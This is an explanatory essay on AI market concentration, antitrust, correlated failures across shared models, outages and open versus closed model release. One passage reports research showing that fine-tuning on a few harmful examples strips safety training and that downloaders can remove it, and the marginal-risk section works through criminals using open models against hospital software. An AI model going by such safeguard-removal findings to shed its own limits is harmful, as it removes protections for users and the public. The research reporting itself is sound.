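Computing and models are the most concentrated, as the economics would predict. Cen and colleagues call the whole network highly concentrated, partly because its HHI is 72 times what it would be if every company had the same number of ties. That is a weak test, since no industry with thousands of firms comes close to equality. The top tenth here also includes about 370 companies, too many to count as a few.

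However, the low HHI values do not show that market concentration is low. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18, and every row in the table is far below that, but the guidelines use market shares, usually measured by sales. This index counts reported ties, so a $250 billion cloud contract can count as much as a small pilot project. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would show more concentration, and for chips the difference is large. A firm with 98% of a market produces an HHI of at least 0.96 by itself, compared with 0.054 in the map. The searches also capped results at the same number for each of the 36 model providers they started from, whether OpenAI or a much smaller firm such as LightOn, which probably makes the largest providers look less dominant than they are.

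The map is better at showing where a failure or a refusal to sell would spread. Cen and colleagues sorted the network into clusters of companies that deal mostly with one another, and counted each company's partners outside its own cluster. In computing and hardware, Nvidia had 165 such partners and its closest rival, AMD, had 48.

Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising. The share of the top tenth and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all the companies, both support this, at least after 2023. They also cite a rise in 1 ÷ HHI, but by their definition a higher value means that the ties are spread more evenly, so this measure counts against their conclusion.

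The measures can disagree because, as an industry grows, its top tenth contains more companies. In an industry of 20 companies, for example, two might hold 40% of the ties each. The top tenth then holds 80%, and the HHI is about 0.32. A few years later there are 200 companies, of which ten hold 8% each and another ten hold 1% each. The top tenth now holds 90%, but the HHI has dropped to about 0.065 because ten companies share the 80% that two held before. Something like this would explain the trends in the map. A growing group of well-connected companies holds more of the ties relative to the many small ones, while the very largest hold a smaller share than before.

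### Prices, newcomers and switching

Sales and prices measure competition more directly, and they have changed quickly. In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek described a market in which GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024 they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. People comparing answers from the best two models would prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which shows that a newcomer with enough money could catch up. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

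Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed the market through 2025 using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. During the year, the number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for others rose from 27 to 90. The price of abilities that only the best models had in 2023 fell roughly a thousandfold. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of use at some point in the year.

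Most of the newcomers offered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so they compete on price. These models cost about 90% less than closed models that do equally well on tests, yet they always accounted for less than 30% of use. Customers evidently get something from closed models that the tests don't measure, or stay for other reasons, such as reliability or habit.

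The turnover at the top may also exaggerate how often customers switch. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a 2026 workshop, reports that a new model rarely takes much demand from another maker's models. When Anthropic releases a new version of its Sonnet model, for instance, most of the demand for it comes from people who used the previous one. The share of firms using several models rose from about a quarter to a half between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to one model. Much of the competition seems to be for new customers and new uses, and this competition matters less once growth slows.

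Switching is also likely to be common on OpenRouter, since the service is designed to make it easy. The data exclude subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, where habit is probably stronger. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, accounted for 69% of all spending on generative AI.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that concentration in the market for running language models has fallen by more than half in three years, from 0.456 to 0.209 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This is like going from about two equal firms to about five, but 0.209 is still above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Du also finds that the price of the cheapest class of models has halved about every 13 months, while the price of flagship models shows no steady decline. One reason is that models which reason at length before they answer cost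 on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023 that there would be a few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind them. The evidence fits that prediction, though the frontier has turned out more competitive than they expected. No firm has a monopoly on the strongest models, but only a few can still build them, and nearly all of these depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

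### What the competition authorities found

Regulators took an interest early, partly because many felt they had acted too late against the big online platforms. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a few companies controlled the data, talent and computing power behind generative AI. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified three main risks: firms that control important inputs might restrict access to them, firms that already dominate other markets might use that power to distort the market for models, and partnerships among the leading companies might extend their dominance. In July 2024 the FTC, the CMA, the US Department of Justice and the European Commission issued a joint statement with similar concerns.

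The FTC also ordered companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue and some say in their partners' decisions. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for other developers to get enough computing power.

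These inquiries informed regulators but led to little action. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under its merger rules, because Microsoft had been influential at OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. That October, the CMA used a newer power to designate Google as having "strategic market status" in search. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA could act on Google's existing dominance in search, but it had no comparable case against any company's foundation model.

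### Whether a few firms are easier to supervise

Some AI safety researchers see an advantage in concentration. A government can inspect five developers more easily than fifty, and a firm without close rivals has less reason to cut testing short to release a model first. Vipra and Korinek take this argument seriously. They add that a monopolist usually sells less than competing firms would, which is normally bad for society but might be good if the product harms people who didn't buy it.

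They also give reasons for doubt. A firm with monopoly profits can afford to develop more powerful models sooner. It can also afford more lobbyists, and Google and Microsoft had already pressed the European Union to put duties on downstream firms instead of on model providers. Concentration also exposes more of the economy to the same model's failures. The present market may combine the drawbacks of concentration and competition, because it has few enough developers that each has political influence but enough that they race each other.

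The leading firms could agree to slow down together, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements. Vipra and Korinek noticed this problem in 2023. They listed release dates among the matters on which model providers might illegally collude, but in the same passage hoped that providers would coordinate to avoid a race to build unsafe models. Companies in other industries had already faced problems under competition law over agreements to reduce environmental damage.

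In September 2026 the conflict reached a US court when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. The companies' leaders had publicly supported slowing AI development, and the subscribers allege that this support amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The complaint makes some sense from a customer's point of view, since someone who pays for a chatbot loses out if its maker agrees with its rivals to improve it more slowly.

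The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, because similar public statements by competitors aren't enough under US law. If they do, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous.

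Before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Vipra and Korinek had also recommended guidance, and it seems the better choice. Regulators could allow companies to share test methods and warnings about dangerous abilities without letting them agree on release dates or prices. A government that wants slower development can require it by law, without any agreement between companies.

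### What competition law and public computing can do

Competition law works best against specific conduct, such as buying a rival or refusing to supply one, but even there firms have found ways around it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer of language models, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. This gave Microsoft much of what it would have got from a takeover. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to stop such deals in advance, since the transfer of knowledge cannot be undone once engineers have changed employers.

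Exclusive contracts are an easier target for regulation, though the companies may negotiate an end to them first. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By April 2026 the partnership was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI was also offering its models through Google's cloud.

Tougher measures also have drawbacks. Vipra and Korinek suggest, as a last resort, separating companies by function, as the United States did with the telephone company AT&T. Investors in a frontier developer could not also own computing or search businesses. This would end many of the circular deals, but it would also cut off independent developers from their richest backers and might leave them weaker against competitors that could still pay for training. Splitting a developer into several smaller ones would be worse, because each would have to pay the fixed cost again. Forcing firms to share their data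 would help newcomers but could conflict with privacy law.

Rules like those for electricity companies look more promising if a few providers become hard to avoid. A provider would have to serve similar customers on similar terms, and could not favour its own products over those of firms that build on its model. Such rules would leave the market concentrated but limit how providers could use their power. They would need a regulator that can tell an unfair refusal to serve a customer from a justified one, which is difficult when the provider cites safety.

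Training would still be expensive, so the Stanford researchers looked to public funding. They compared the computing facilities they had in mind to the Hubble telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, which no university could have built alone. They also considered volunteer computing, in which people lend their computers to a shared project. Folding@home has done this successfully for protein simulations, but training a large model requires computers to exchange huge amounts of data, and home internet connections are too slow for this to work easily.

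In the United States, the proposal became the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. A federal task force recommended in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year for researchers across the country. One company might spend roughly that much on a single leading model. The pilot, which began in 2024, relied partly on donations from the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft.

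Public computing on this scale can support research that companies have little reason to do, though it will not create a competitor to OpenAI or Google. Researchers can study and adapt an open-weight model for a small fraction of the cost of training it. But the Stanford researchers warned that examining a finished model can reveal a flaw without showing how to train a model that lacks it. To learn that, people outside the companies must be able to train large models too, since some abilities appear only at that size.

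## How reliance on the same models spreads the same failures

The Stanford researchers compared a flaw in a widely used foundation model to a defective part used in many different cars. They worried most about decisions about people. If employers, lenders and public offices all adapt the same model, and its output is wrong for a certain kind of person, that person may face the same mistake from all of them. Researchers call reliance on the same or very similar systems algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

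Products can fail together in three ways. They may use the same model or service. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same one to screen résumés. They may also use different models whose makers trained them on the same data. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often recognise a cow by the green grass behind it, so models from separate laboratories can all miss a cow on a beach. Finally, products may depend on the same supplier's computers and stop working when those computers fail. These problems need different remedies. Adding a second model may not correct a mistake, because both models may have learned it from the same web pages, and a backup supplier keeps a product running but doesn't improve its decisions.

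### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can do harm even when the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer gets a ranking of the candidates either from its own manager or from an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The employers then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

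Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. Second, the employer who chooses second must be better off when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however good the managers are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each employer will prefer whatever the other does. Yet the two hires together would be better if both employers had kept their managers.

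The loss falls on the employer who chooses second. If both employers use the same algorithm, the second gets the algorithm's runner-up. If the second relies on its own manager instead, and the manager disagrees with the algorithm about who is best, it gets the manager's first choice. A slightly more accurate algorithm may therefore not make up for losing the manager's independent opinion.

For example, suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0. Managers and the algorithm rank candidates according to the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. A manager ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If each employer relies on its own manager, the two hires are worth 12.41 in total on average. If both use the same algorithm, the total falls to 12.36. Neither employer has a reason to switch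 back alone, because when its competitor uses the algorithm, its own hire is worth an average of 6.18 with the algorithm and 6.14 with its manager.

The loss here is tiny, and an algorithm that ranked the best candidate first 61% of the time would already do better than the two managers. The theorem proves that a tool can be the better choice for each employer individually but leave employers worse off as a group if they all use it. It doesn't prove that this is common.

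### Exclusion from a whole field

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, are more concerned with the people employers turn away. They argue that a single arbitrary rejection usually doesn't wrong anybody. A manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to a sensible decision from a private employer. Arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when the same rule governs much of a field, such as hiring or lending, because it then closes off a large share of a person's opportunities. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

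Ordinary fairness tests can miss this harm because an algorithm could select men and women at equal rates and still repeatedly reject the same individuals. Creel and Hellman therefore propose making decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary rule.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most thorough reply. (Raghavan also helped devise the model with two employers.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A runner-up whom one employer rejects may well get the next job, because the first choice has already been hired. Sharing an algorithm changes which ten people go without, and it may make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine. Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent judgement more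 seriously. They think an employer could recover it by combining many algorithms into one, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

Their arithmetic is right for one round of hiring. Over several rounds, though, a shared algorithm may reject the same ten people each time, while separate algorithms would spread the rejections among more people. Many decisions also don't involve a fixed number of places. If every speech recogniser misunderstands somebody's accent, nobody else is better understood as a result.

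### Measuring whether failures coincide

Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if systems fail independently. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, allow for this with a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates.

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject the same 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of them. If all three actually reject the same 12%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 12 ÷ 2.7, or about 4.4. A ratio of 1 means that the failures coincide as often as chance would predict. If the employers made identical mistakes, all three would reject the same 30%, and the ratio would be 11.1.

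That maximum depends on the systems' accuracy. If each employer wrongly rejected only 5%, identical mistakes would produce a ratio of 400. A high ratio can therefore describe very few people, so the observed rate should be reported with it.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the employers share anything. Suppose a quarter of the applicants have unusual careers, and each employer independently rejects 75% of them but only 15% of the rest. Each employer rejects 30% of applicants overall, but all three reject the same 10.8%, which gives a ratio of 4. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues more generally that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on what one assumes independent systems would do, and on which systems and cases one compares. The result for the rejected applicant is the same either way, but if unusual careers are the cause, buying from different suppliers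 won't solve the problem.

### Evidence from commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for shared failures in commercial products. They used records from 2020 to 2022 of three competing systems' results on each of eleven data sets. The systems recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces, or whether a text was positive or negative. The suppliers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. The expected rates and ratios below follow from the error rates they published.

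| Data set and task | Error rates of the three systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, opinions in text | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 |
| RAFDB, emotions in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| WAIMAI, opinions in text | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT, spoken commands | 2%, 3%, 8% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

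In all eleven data sets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Toups and colleagues easily labelled the examples they looked at, which is some evidence that these cases were not just hard.

Competition did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, on average only 10% of its improvement was on cases that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its mistakes on the WAIMAI dataset, none of them on texts that the other two systems had also got wrong.

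Human judgement is not always more varied than that of AI models. Toups and colleagues also compared models with dermatologists on photographs of skin disease, and the dermatologists tended even more than the models to get the same photographs right or wrong. But the models' results coincided more on darker skin than on lighter skin, a difference the dermatologists' results did not show.

### Evidence from language models

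All of those systems are older than today's language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance with three wrong answers to choose from. On a second set of 12,032 questions and 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

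Two models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. They also agreed more if both were accurate, even when nothing else linked them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow. This weakens the hope that better models will solve the problem, because although they will make fewer mistakes, a second model will be less likely to catch them.

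Some of the models' agreement on wrong answers comes from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random.

In *Monocultural Biases* (September 2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested hiring decisions by ten open-weight models, each from a different provider. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a vacancy in one of 76 occupations. The researchers then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and ran every version 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other candidate more than half the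 time. If each model independently turned down half the candidates, about 1% would count as excluded.

The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and 17.3% afterwards. Much of this increase may reflect better screening, since the finished models gave more weight to how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the vacancy. But merit cannot explain why the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and only 14.5% of the younger ones, since the two groups had the same qualifications.

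The experiment used short profiles instead of full résumés, and models small enough to run on one chip, so the percentages may not carry over to real recruitment. The pattern still differs from what researchers have found among human recruiters. In a large American experiment that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so applicants could try many other firms that were less biased.

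### Whether adaptation and choice restore diversity

Firms that use the same model still fine-tune it, write their own prompts, or buy from several suppliers, and each of these might make their mistakes less alike.

How a shared model is adapted somewhat affects how often the resulting systems fail together. In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues adapted a language model, RoBERTa, to four text-classification tasks. Failures coincided most when they trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model. Fine-tuning reduced the overlap, but changing every parameter reduced it no more than changing fewer than one in a thousand. With images, models that shared a foundation model failed together less than models the researchers had trained from scratch on the same celebrity photographs. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had picked up the same quirks from the small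 data set they shared.

Prompts seem to do less. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which new prompts and more random sampling failed to make a single model's output much more varied. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how much several agents running on the same model add to one another's forecasts. The calculation is

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

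where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Using models from different suppliers helps more, though less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge how sentences relate to each other, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This second result probably exaggerates the problem, because even perfect forecasters would make correlated errors. Three of them would all give a coin toss a 50% chance, and so all miss the outcome by the same amount in the same direction.

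Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market shows most clearly how applicants benefit when employers use different models. Twenty employers with the same vacancy each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their language model ranked highest. If all of them used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When they picked models at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got none. Independent rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, so excluding them was not a mistake.

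Variety therefore removed most of the exclusion, but much remained. Variety can also have drawbacks. When Kim and colleagues limited each employer to one hire, employers found the best candidates by using the newest models, even though these models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

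Diversity among models does not always lower accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow many equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. But a single employer has little reason to look for a model that disagrees with its competitors' models, and it cannot easily see whom those competitors rejected. Bone and colleagues want regulators to compare hiring tools across firms. They also suggest that firms use their own examples for post-training instead of the same public collections.

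### When a supplier goes offline

Unlike a shared flaw, an outage is obvious to everyone at once. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed its software. ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X became unreachable for many people for several hours. Neither AI model had failed, but a firm that had paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both.

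ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone. The providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The overlap may have been a coincidence, the services may have shared a hidden dependency, or users may have switched from one failed service to the next and overloaded it.

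A second supplier protects a firm much better against outages than against shared mistakes, as long as the two suppliers don't rely on the same company further upstream. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time. Abridge, which also has its own models, would presumably lose only part of its product if OpenAI went offline. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also keep working through a provider's outage, but it will still have whatever flaws came with the model.

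## Forms of release, from closed models to open weights

A firm can run its own copy of a model only if the provider lets people download it. Other forms of release leave the provider with more control. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges the options on six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) argues for the middle of that range. It proposes that developers let people use a model at arm's length, restrict dangerous uses, and stop users from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse engineering the model.

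### What each form allows

| Form of release | What a user can do | What the provider can still do | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless they work there | Monitor, change or switch off the model | Theft of the model |
| Hosted access | Send prompts and build products on the answers | Record and filter use, change the model, close accounts | The spread of answers that users have saved |
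| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a private version on their own examples | Also screen the examples and delete the version | The same |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, alter and copy the model, even offline | Publish a better version, sue over a broken licence | The release itself |
| Full release with data and code | Also check and repeat the training, given enough computing power | The same | Also the publication of the data |

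With hosted access, a provider can fix a fault for all its customers at once. It can also make changes that some don't want, or stop offering the model. Access can also end for political reasons. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

Hosted fine-tuning, which the job site Indeed used for its messages, weakens the provider's control. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, could undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the altered model was still on OpenAI's computers, so the company could test it, refuse to run it or delete it.

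Once people have downloaded a model, the provider can do none of these things. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Later Llama models came with a licence that forbids certain uses. Meta can enforce this licence against an identifiable company, but it can hardly do so against an anonymous user who removes the model's safety training.

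Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the material they used to build them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases and finds that none includes the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. By contrast, a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code. With all three, a researcher can check whether the training data included the questions in a test, or retrain the model without some of the data to see what changes.

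### GPT-2 and the case for release

A provider can also widen access in steps. OpenAI began the best-known attempt in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had also published their own model of the same size by that time, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

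Bommasani and colleagues describe GPT-2's staged release as a way to allow time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt. They also make a general argument for releasing models. Governments and other organisations capable of cyberwarfare or large disinformation campaigns can probably build a similar model themselves, so a release adds little to the danger they pose. The added danger comes mainly from people who can use a model but couldn't build one, and Bommasani and colleagues expected them to produce spam and fake reviews or cheat on tests. They weigh these harms against the benefit of letting many people try and scrutinise a model, since the few teams able to build one cannot imagine all its good uses or find all its flaws.

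They concluded that the benefits outweigh the harms, except for models trained on private data such as medical records. They thought companies were unlikely to publish their proprietary models, and recommended releasing these in stages, with a neutral board choosing the early users.

### The same argument in 2026

The 2021 argument left out capable attackers because they could build their own models, but most of them no longer can. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and even specialist companies find it hard to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ransomware gangs and most governments have no realistic chance of training a comparable model.

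People who could never build a model can use an open-weight one for more than writing spam. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Breaking into computers requires many of the same skills.

Hardware is still an obstacle to running large open models. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 takes up 3 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, more than any single chip can hold. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on one chip scores 23 points below the leading model on a general index of ability, and the best that runs on one server scores 10 points below. An attacker without the hardware can rent servers or pay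 one of the many companies that run open models for others, but those companies can keep records and close accounts.

Wide access has brought the benefits that Bommasani and colleagues hoped for, including for languages that companies neglect. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Neither application needs a model close to the frontier, which makes it easier to support releasing most models while hesitating over the strongest few.

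### Marginal risk, step by step

For those few, somebody has to judge how much risk a particular release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing this marginal risk, which it defines as the extra risk from an open model beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. The example here is a criminal gang that might use a downloaded model to find weaknesses in a hospital's software and demand a ransom.

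1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst specifies who would attack whom, and how. "Cybercrime" is too vague, because a model may help with one kind of attack and not with another.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Gangs already extort money from hospitals, using stolen passwords, known flaws and automatic tools that search software for new ones. They can also use a hosted model until its provider notices.
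3. **Establish the existing defences.** Software makers run the same search tools and pay outsiders who report flaws. Hospitals install updates and keep backups.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** This means comparing what the gang could achieve with and without the open model. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found no good evidence that open models made a difference to the search for software flaws. Today's models are much better programmers. In figures collected by Mozilla, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 on a test of work at a computer terminal, and its closest closed rival 88.8. That is evidence of ability, but no substitute for the comparison.
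5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** A software maker can run the same model on its own code and repair what it finds. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner may have no update to install.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** A favourable verdict here assumes that defenders get equally good models at least as early as the gang does, and that hospitals install updates promptly.

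The marginal risk in this example is probably higher than it was in 2024, because the gang would gain a capable assistant that no provider can monitor. How much higher depends largely on how fast hospitals update their software, which no one could learn by examining the model alone. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on misuse and found that most studies had skipped some of these steps. They did conclude that open image models had made one problem worse, the creation of fake sexual images of real people.

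The method has a weakness when developers release models often. If each new model makes an attack 10% easier than the last one did, every release looks tolerable, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as easy. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, would avoid this.

### The case for holding back the strongest models

Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence before anyone restricts a model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues worry more that evidence will arrive too late, since nobody can recall a model after its release. They accept that most models can safely be open, but argue that some future ones may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They also doubt the comparison with open-source software, which wide scrutiny makes safer because people find flaws and users install the fixes.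 Researchers often don't know how to fix a flaw in a model, and people who want to exploit it can keep the old version.

They ask what people hope to gain from openness and look for other ways to get it. Researchers could study a closed model through special access, and rewards for reporting flaws could attract more researchers. Developers could widen access gradually as they learn about the risks. They could also share profits to spread the benefits more widely, or give the public a say in important decisions to spread control.

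These substitutes for open weights work better for scrutiny than for control. A researcher with deep enough access to a hosted model can learn much of what a download would reveal. But a hospital that depends on a hosted model can still lose access to it, even if the provider shares its profits. One developer's decision to withhold weights does little if a competitor soon publishes a similar model, so the value of withholding them depends on how far behind the open models are.

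### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind closed models.

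The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka can compare only public models, so the lag behind what the leading companies use internally may be longer. Mozilla used a different measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.

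The gap is wider for some kinds of work. On a test of professional tasks, Mozilla puts Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400)),

so graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Many customers seem to think the cheaper model good enough. On the marketplace OpenRouter, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though, and Mozilla's own survey finds that open models reach finished products less often than closed ones, mainly because they are harder to set up and maintain.

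A company may have good commercial reasons to give away an expensive model. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026, and three days later it had to stop accepting subscriptions because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's computers would allow.

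### The companies' letter against restrictions

American companies debated the same question that month. On 24 July, a group of them published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Its 25 initial signers included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signers, including OpenAI and Google but still not Anthropic. OpenAI signed even though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had recently warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

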